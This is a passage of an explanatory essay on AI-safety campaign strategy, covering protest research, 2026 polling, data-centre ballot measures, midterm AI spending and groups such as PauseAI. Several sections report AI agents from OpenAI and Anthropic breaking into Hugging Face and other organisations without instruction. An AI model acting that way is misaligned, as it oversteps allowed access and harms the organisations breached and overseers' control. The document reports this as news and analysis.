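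Feinberg and his colleagues defined extreme protests as those that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The definition doesn't include hostile speech as such, so campaigners can't learn from the experiments whether a peaceful march with vicious placards would lose as much sympathy as a polite blockade.

A movement can also divide the work between groups. Fuller, drawing on the sociologist Herbert Haines, describes how a radical wing may help the moderates. Officials who dislike the radicals become more willing to negotiate with the moderates, donors give the moderates more money, and the moderates raise their demands. In the 1950s white authorities in the Deep South drove the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) underground as too radical. Once other groups began organising sit-ins in the early 1960s, it looked moderate, and contributions to it grew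 tenfold over several years. Some of that money would presumably have come anyway, because civil rights had become the biggest story in the country.

Experiments avoid this problem. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more if they also read about a radical one, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics produced this effect, but a radical agenda alone did not. The results fit those of *The Activist's Dilemma*, which two of the three researchers also worked on. Together, the papers suggest that blocking a road turns people against the group that does it but increases support for moderate groups in the same movement.

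In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern in Britain. They surveyed the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no similar country without the protest to compare with Britain, so other events that month may have contributed to the rise.

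In *What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover see weaker evidence for the benefits of a nonviolent radical wing than for those of nonviolence and large numbers. A violent wing is riskier for the moderates. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared mass nonviolent campaigns around the world with and without an armed movement alongside them, and found no overall benefit from armed movements. Armed movements tended to reduce participation in the peaceful campaigns, and high participation was one of those campaigns' main strengths.

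## How widely is concern about AI shared, and whom do people blame?

Campaigners for civil rights and same-sex marriage had to win over a public that often opposed them. Campaigners on AI risk start from a better position, because most Americans are already uneasy about AI. But people can dislike AI without fearing that it will kill anyone, and they can want strict rules for AI companies without letting the issue affect their vote.

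### Dislike, fear and votes

In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). They were less negative about its effect on them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% calling it bad.

A third of them (33%) saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. That is a lot of people for such an extreme possibility, though "high" might mean 5% to one person and 60% to another. Still, fewer people rated extinction as a high risk than any other risk, and far more said the same of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). The order was similar a year earlier. In a 2025 poll by a group called Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every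 demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Support for regulation is broader than either dislike or fear. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Few people are likely to say they oppose human control of AI, so the first figure probably overstates support for any particular law. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it, and faster than China.

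The share of voters who say AI matters to their vote depends heavily on how pollsters ask. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of registered voters taken about a month before the November 2026 midterm elections. In it, 44% called AI very important to their vote, which ranked it 11th of 16 issues, while 84% said the same of the economy. Around election day, the AP Voter Poll surveyed more than 100,000 people, and about a quarter of voters called AI a "crucial" factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). NBC used the same survey but counted everyone who called AI and data centres a "crucial or major" factor, which came to 56%, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

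At the other extreme, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last, at 1%, when his firm asked what had driven people's votes. He gave the figure in a webinar, and Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports it without a sample size. All these figures could be right, because voters can call AI crucial, along with many other issues, and still choose a candidate mainly for another reason.

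Democrats are more worried than Republicans on every measure below. The data-centre question comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. The academics who ran the survey describe it in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026).

| Answer, August to October 2026 | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society (Ipsos) | 57% | 63% | 47% |
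| High risk of human extinction (Ipsos) | 33% | 40% | 24% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | about 75% | about 50% |
| Opposes a data centre in own community (academics) | 65% | 76% | 52% |
| AI is very important to my vote (Pew, registered voters) | 44% | 54% | 34% |

The gaps between the parties run from 16 to about 25 points and may be fairly new. In 2025 Pew found that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI, as Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) notes. The surveys asked different questions, so this is only weak evidence that the parties have moved apart. Even among Republicans, about half think AI is moving too fast, and a small majority would oppose a data centre near their homes.

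### When people began to worry

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. The latest figure, from a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, is the same as the one from three years before. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern levelled off after the first two years among people aged 30 and over but kept rising among those under 30, of whom 55% are now more concerned than excited.

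Concern about AI had spread to half the country before campaigners were attacking AI companies on any significant scale. The first protests outside the companies' offices, in 2023, were tiny. The hunger strikes outside AI laboratories, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes, came in 2025. Even in March 2026, a protest outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

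The cause of the jump is harder to identify. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried it, well-known scientists signed public warnings, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and newspapers covered these events constantly. A national poll taken once a year can't separate these influences. Many Americans already distrusted technology companies because of social media, so a campaigner who believes a cause needs an enemy could argue that the public had one before anybody campaigned.

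Quinnipiac University's polls suggest a second rise in concern. In March 2026, 55% of 1,397 adults said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, and 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Pew's number hardly moved over roughly the same period, perhaps because its question has a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in 2026. Somebody who is excited about medical research and increasingly afraid for their job could choose that answer every year.

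This second rise did coincide with louder attacks on the companies, from politicians and from people fighting data centres, but also with warnings from the companies themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that AI would cause an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. At the webinar Mills reports on, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said such warnings had reinforced people's anxieties. If he is right, the people acylhalide wants to cast as the enemy have helped to spread concern about AI.

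### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. OpenAI then found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the break-in during a test. At the end of the month Anthropic said that its models had breached three other organisations. These were the first widely reported cases in which AI systems, without anyone's instruction, did something like what campaigners had warned about. If events can change public opinion without a campaign, these should have changed it.

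Polls give some sign that the public noticed the break-ins. In the October Ipsos poll, more people rated hacking as a high risk than any other risk, including job losses, which had been the standard worry for years. In the September YouGov survey, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. We have no results for either question from before July, so we don't know how many people already felt this way.

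Rougher comparisons show no large change. Opposition to a local data centre was 65% in both Quinnipiac's March poll and the academics' August survey. Similarly, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in March, and 57% called it bad for society in October. Because different pollsters asked different questions, opinion could have shifted by several points without these comparisons showing it.

Opinion probably didn't shift greatly between August 2025 and October 2026, despite a ten-point difference between polls. In August 2025 an Ipsos poll for Reuters found that 47% of more than 4,400 adults thought AI was bad for humanity, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. The October 2026 figure was ten points higher. But less than a third said in 2025 that AI wasn't bad for humanity, so at least a fifth took neither side, while nearly everybody took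 a side in 2026. Pushing undecided people to choose could by itself produce much of the increase.

The break-ins also hurt organisations that most people had never dealt with. They may have mattered more to politicians and company employees than to the public, or they may come to matter more if something similar happens to a bank or a hospital.

### Trust in companies and in government

People tend to doubt that AI companies will manage the technology responsibly on their own, according to CBS News' report on the September survey, and more want the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Optimism and pessimism about AI didn't closely follow party lines in that survey.

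They don't have much faith in the government either. In May 2026, two-thirds of 2,064 adults told YouGov that US government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately (CBS News, 2026). Most Democrats and most independents took this view, while Republicans were divided, possibly because their own party was in power. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. People can still want regulation while doubting that the present government will write good rules. But their distrust makes it harder to campaign for government action, as the climate experiment on trust in politicians suggested.

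The May survey also asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they also wanted to advance science and medicine or to make everyday tasks easier. Most people are suspicious of the companies but credit them with some good intentions, which is far from an "us versus them" view.

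After the election, Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and people put AI companies and data centres alongside familiar targets, health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard a vaguer concern from voters. "They weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI," he said. He said they felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control.

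### The fight over data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers that run AI systems and other online services. The largest use as much electricity as a city. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 measures restricting data centres that passed and 13 favouring data centres that failed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Six earlier local votes in 2026 had also gone against data centres.

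The margins were wide. In Ohio, where 21 of the 41 measures were on the ballot, 79% of voters in Sunbury backed a ban on large facilities, and 87% in Perry voted to make developers who want certain tax breaks give the community financial guarantees. Majorities that large must have included many supporters of both parties.

People who agreed on this also organised. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes a statewide coalition of lawyers and ordinary residents who helped more than a dozen communities write their ballot language. One of the local leaders, Barry Blankenship, got involved after developers proposed two projects near his home in Trenton. He said the result showed that "we can beat money and we can beat big tech". His group opposed the developers and technology companies, and targeted the local officials who approve building projects.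 Some measures elsewhere in Ohio proposed recalling officials who had supported data centres.

But when the academics asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed a local data centre, most of the common answers were about the data centre itself. Harm to the environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups had called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When told that data centres keep services such as Netflix running, some participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why anybody needed more.

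People who despise technology companies might still cite water use when asked about a data centre, so the survey could understate hostility to those companies. Even so, a concrete local problem seems able to mobilise people who don't regard an AI company as a villain. The same people may have no view on whether AI could escape human control. Capping a data centre's size because of its electricity use does not directly make the models inside it safer.

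The results are also weaker evidence about the country as a whole than 40 out of 41 suggests. Most towns that held a vote had already had a row over a project, and nine of the measures weren't binding. Only five were complete bans. Many of the others apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts (roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes), or for a fixed period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that the new limits may even benefit the owners of existing data centres, who will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

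### AI in the midterm elections

On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two networks of political groups had spent heavily to influence what the winners would do about AI. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation and got most of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that, by one count before the election, half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main fund came from Anthropic. An AI company was paying for a large part of the campaign to regulate AI companies, which makes it awkward to treat "the companies" as an outgroup.

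NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (with two races still undecided). Many of the candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry's side, were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it did better. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, according to which only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

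Leading the Future planned advertisements about matters such as immigration and economic opportunity, which needn't mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The crypto industry had taken the same approach in 2024. If the group had expected voters to like AI, it would presumably have talked about it.

The group's best-known victory came in June, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", although Public First, the main pro-regulation group, had spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much as the industry's group. After the victory, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million.

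Many Democrats ran against technology companies by name or by implication. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and beat him. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

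These results don't show that attacking the AI industry wins elections. Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, in a year when consumer prices had risen by 3.7% and about 9 in 10 voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

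The academics' August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence than the election results alone, but people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

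Brown's line about Husted also shows how easily blame can shift from an industry to a politician, in this case a Republican senator whom many Democratic voters already had reason to dislike. This is close to what one would expect from Alexander's essay, and it may be an efficient way to win a Senate seat. If other Democrats copy it, Republicans who worry about AI could start to see that worry as Democratic, as happened with the Green New Deal.

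So far, some Republicans have moved the other way. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the governorship of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

### Testing whether it helps to name a company

None of these polls or elections can tell a campaigner whether to name OpenAI in a leaflet, because nobody in them chose at random which voters would hear the name. An experiment modelled on the one in which doctors named opponents of climate action could do it. Each participant would join one of five groups at random:

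- One group reads nothing.
- One reads a short account of the Hugging Face break-in that blames "an AI company's" agents.
- One reads the same account with OpenAI's name in it.
- One also reads that OpenAI's president has given millions of dollars to a group that opposes strict regulation.
- One reads all of this in contemptuous language.

The second and third groups would differ only in the company's name. Comparing the third with the fourth would show the effect of presenting the company as an opponent, and comparing the fourth with the fifth would show the effect of hostility. The first three texts would need neutral sentences to match the others in length, or a difference might just reflect how much people had read. Everybody would then say whether they supported a specific law, such as compulsory testing before release, and have the chance to act, such as by messaging their representative.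 The researchers should ask again a month later.

Going by the climate experiments, the differences would be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of the four groups that read something and in the group that reads nothing, or 7,850 in all. Finding out whether Republicans and Democrats each respond that way would take about twice as many. Repeating the test with Anthropic's name would also be worthwhile, since its models broke into other organisations too but it has paid for a campaign in favour of regulation. Readers who learn both facts might find it harder to decide whose side the company is on.

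## Must campaigners on AI risk treat companies and governments as opponents?

Campaigners on AI risk have had to choose a strategy without the results of an experiment like that. Some oppose the companies openly, and some work with or for them. Others make demands that the companies resist but try not to stir up hostility towards the people in charge. The writer Anton Leicht thinks AI safety organisations shouldn't try to build a popular movement of any kind.

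### Groups that oppose the companies

acylhalide, who thinks AI companies must become an outgroup, gives Holly Elmore and John Sherman as examples of people doing the right kind of work. Elmore founded the US branch of PauseAI, an international group that wants a halt to the development of more advanced AI. Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production, runs the AI Risk Network and tries to explain the danger of extinction to people with no technical background.

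PauseAI treats the leading AI companies as opponents. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that "we shouldn't trust industry", a lesson he drew from Exxon's lies about climate change. He objected to sorting AI companies into good guys and bad guys because he thinks they are all in the same dangerous race.

But PauseAI is less hostile than acylhalide's argument would require. It forbids its members to break the law, and de Simone wants to avoid "at all costs" the party divide over climate change. At a march in London in February 2026, Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, made an appeal closer to ingroup solidarity than to an attack. He told the crowd to look at how many different concerns had led them all to the same conclusion, "slow down" (quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*).

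Pull The Plug, a British group that organised the march with PauseAI, is more confrontational. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, which reprints a Guardian report, describes members interrupting a dinner in a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender, wanted to show people that they could make executives uncomfortable. At a conference in September, another member stood on a chair and said that, at best, "the men handling this technology are completely incompetent". The outburst got 153,000 likes on Instagram, but the group had about 300 members at the time, so its hostility had attracted much more attention than it had members.

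Even Pull The Plug denies being against technology or AI. According to its *About Us* page, it opposes "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and make decisions that the British government would have to carry out.

The group closest to acylhalide's plan is probably Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched in the United States in August 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* calls for "the people", not "big tech CEOs", to determine the future of AI, which clearly divides "us" from "them". The group held walkouts in 50 cities and college campuses on 20 October. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

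None of these groups has followed acylhalide in making governments part of the outgroup. Irreplaceable wants Congress to pass a law. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* advertises a march on 5 December. It complains that "the government and Big Tech" have promised jobs and growth that haven't arrived, but then asks the government to regulate. These campaigners hope to win politicians over.

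Events seem to matter more than slogans in recruiting volunteers for PauseAI. The Guardian reported that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That is almost 14 times the rate before the break-in. PauseAI also held protests in three cities that week, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

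### A promise to stop if everyone stops

Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, takes a hostile tone, but its demand doesn't depend on hostility. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), it wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause the development of more advanced models if every other major company credibly does the same. At a march in San Francisco in July 2026, Trazzi led chants of expletives about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but he also told the marchers, "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop."

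He was describing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are only two companies, and the numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| | The other company pauses | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company pauses | 5 | 0 |
| This company races | 8 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whether the other pauses (8 against 5) or races (2 against 0). So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both paused. If one promises to pause only when the other does, the other has to choose between pausing together, for 5 each, and racing together, for 2 each, so it pauses.

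This works only if each company can check that the other has stopped, and both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Suppose the executives think the danger is small and a pause would ruin their share price, so that pausing together is worth only 1 to them. The promise then gives them no reason to stop, and somebody outside has to change the payoffs with a law or bad publicity.

Much of the argument over hostility depends on whether executives are closer to being stuck in a race they would like to leave, in which case campaigners can help them, or to being opponents whom campaigners will have to beat. Executives' public statements don't settle this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" in January 2026 when an interviewer raised a collective pause. In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

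Stop the AI Race has since taken its demand to governments. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to call for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human mental abilities. zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), an AFP report in Greek, quotes one protester, the former software engineer Zack Davis, who argued that OpenAI would get ahead if only Anthropic slowed down, and that China would get ahead if only the United States did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, had proposed a draft agreement in May, modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

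An organiser could make a demand like this without casting anyone as a villain or insulting them. It hasn't drawn large crowds, though. Trazzi counted nearly 200 marchers in San Francisco in March. For July, Financial Express gives about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives just over 200. Irreplaceable's more direct attack on chief executives drew far fewer people to the same company, but its protest was on a Tuesday, which may have reduced turnout.

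### Working with the companies

People who prefer cooperation take safety jobs at AI companies, advise officials, or write technical proposals for both. Transformer credits this approach with some results, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and rules on testing and transparency in the European Union's AI Act. But Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay parts of the Act. Officials adopted these measures without much public pressure, and there was little to stop their successors from dropping them.

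Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for his theory of how one careful company can improve the others. He asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and journalists can have a similar influence. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

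Amodei is describing his own company's success, and outsiders cannot easily check his claim that rivals copy Anthropic for this reason. But if he is right, the method depends on recruits, customers and journalists caring about safety. Campaigners who make the public care more would then strengthen the method, even if they march against Anthropic.

### The case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht objects to a mass movement even if it is friendly to the companies. He opposes AI safety organisations and donors setting out to create a movement for their own purposes, but not members of the public taking up the subject by themselves.

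He doubts that many people will march about losing control of AI, so organisers would have to recruit those who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of big technology firms. A movement holds such people together with simple demands that stay the same for years, but the rules needed to make AI safer change with the technology. If a movement had formed around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, its main demand would now be useless.

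The leaders of a popular movement on AI risk would also struggle to show progress. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, as drink-driving deaths did. No one can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards whatever its members find easiest to fight for.

It might also celebrate the wrong things. Leicht's example is a company that stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally, which may look like a victory but make matters worse. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, later suggested something similar. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

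Leicht's other main worry is credibility. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from passing their own AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed conservatives' anger was genuine. A few thousand calls matter to a politician mainly as a sign of what millions of other people think. If it turns out that AI safety donors organised the callers, the calls are no longer evidence of wider opinion, and politicians may dismiss unprompted opposition as well.

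He would prefer separate groups with narrow concerns. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on laws against sexual images of children, and suggests similar groups for artists worried about copyright and workers worried about their jobs. These groups could help pass AI rules without calling themselves an AI safety movement.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called this "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in any case, and that whoever brings organised voters will shape the law. He thinks concerns about jobs, children and data centres will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but conversations among rich men in San Francisco about extinction won't. Sherman thinks campaigners have to take such "side roads" because the direct one hasn't worked. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, says technical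 experts underestimate how much the public can understand.

Leicht's example of a movement with a fixed goal, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, can also be used against his argument. He points out that its voters did not stay with UKIP, the party most closely identified with it. But many of them later followed Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, to a new party that campaigned mainly on immigration and won 14% of the vote in 2024. Supporters can evidently accept a new demand if they think it belongs to the same struggle. That wouldn't reassure Leicht much, since an AI safety movement's new demand might have little to do with safety.

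Events in 2026 give some support to his fear of drift. The bartender joined Pull The Plug because of catastrophic risks, but the group's call for its December march lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centres and harm to women and minorities, and doesn't mention extinction. On credibility, the Guardian report says that technology insiders fund several of the campaigns, and that Pull The Plug's backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry. The investor Marc Andreessen has already called warnings about AI risk propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money". It's less clear that politicians have listened to him, since many courted voters who opposed data centres, and AI safety donors weren't behind most of those voters' opposition.

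### Companies that issue the warnings

Campaigners could expose tobacco companies for falsely denying that cigarettes were dangerous, but AI companies often warn about the dangers of AI themselves. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. He meant this as a criticism of the AI safety community.

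The campaigners, too, would find it hard to separate "us" from "them". Fournes is a machine-learning engineer, Trazzi used to do AI research, and people who work in AI joined the San Francisco march in July. Coxon's warning was valuable to PauseAI because he had worked at Anthropic. A campaign that treats everyone at the companies as an enemy may make other employees less willing to speak out. It could welcome those who leave, as many hostile movements have welcomed defectors, but it would still lose the help of those who stay.

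Whether a company is an opponent depends partly on what a campaign wants. Anthropic is an ally of people who want compulsory testing and an opponent of those who want a pause, since Amodei rejects one. OpenAI is harder to classify because Altman agreed with Amodei in September that the industry had to slow down, but OpenAI's president had been one of the main funders of the political network that opposed strict rules. Campaigners can point out that contradiction and demand that OpenAI resolve it without calling either OpenAI leader wicked.

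### What agreement produced in 2026

2026 should have been a good year for cooperation between campaigners and AI companies. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. In September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He wrote that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

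His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

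The outside evaluators would do the checking that a conditional pause needs. Amodei committed Anthropic to them without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that xAI had raised $20 billion, partly to build its systems faster.

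On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor to check it again, and sets up a board committee to receive the results. But the government does not appoint the auditors, and there is no common testing method. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its terms could later become law (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

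The letter, the essay and the accord all won agreement from the companies, but none had produced a binding federal rule by November. Amodei was then proposing one himself, a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies let AI build its own successors. Anthropic had already begun working with its evaluators. That is a real change in what one company does, but a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal backing.

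It's hard to tell how much outside pressure contributed to any of this. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was improving itself and the Hugging Face break-in. He doesn't mention the people who swore at him outside his office in July. Trump signed the accord five weeks before elections in which many candidates attacked technology companies, but the timing is only suggestive. The employees probably had more influence than the marchers because they are harder for a company to replace.

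Critics of cooperation call this kind of result "safetywashing", meaning that companies use safety work as cover while carrying on as before. They have a good example in the accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. Cooperation also tends to make people ask for less. A researcher who needs Anthropic's permission to study its models may ask for better evaluations and leave the question of a pause to others.

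Open opposition has no better a record on this point. PauseAI has campaigned since 2023, but AI development has not been paused. Opposition has come closest to success with local limits on data centres, which do little to reduce the danger that AI escapes human control.

### What opposition may cost

acylhalide and the acquaintance agreed that hostile campaigns make it harder to work with companies and officials. There is little sign so far that companies stop listening because someone has insulted them, since Amodei called for a slowdown two months after the July march. The cost may fall instead on researchers and policy specialists whom officials associate with the protesters. Leicht reports that senior people in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice that they can link to the large donors.

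Organisations do worry about this. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

The experiments on radical groups suggest that a moderate group can look more reasonable beside a disruptive one. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, an unpopular group that blocked major roads but drew so much attention to home insulation that moderate groups then made progress on it. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public can tell the groups apart. He doubts that it can happen in AI safety, because few people know which group is which and the same donors may be funding both kinds.

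There is better evidence for the danger of partisan capture. Most of the 18 partners Irreplaceable lists are progressive groups, such as Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE. The sign-up form for Pull The Plug's march invites people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. A conservative who fears AI might agree with everything these campaigns say about chief executives and still feel out of place. The problem in these cases comes more from the campaigns' allies than from their hostility to companies, which many conservatives share. De Simone's hope of keeping PauseAI open to both parties is therefore compatible with strong criticism of the industry, but perhaps not with joining every willing coalition.

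The most serious harm attributed to treating companies and governments as opponents is violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. The 20-year-old suspect had reportedly used PauseAI's public online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate campaigning did not lead to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. It is also reasonable to worry that contempt for named individuals encourages the few people who might attack them, and one case can't show which effect is larger. Campaigners can criticise what a company does without taking that risk.

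### Machines and rival states

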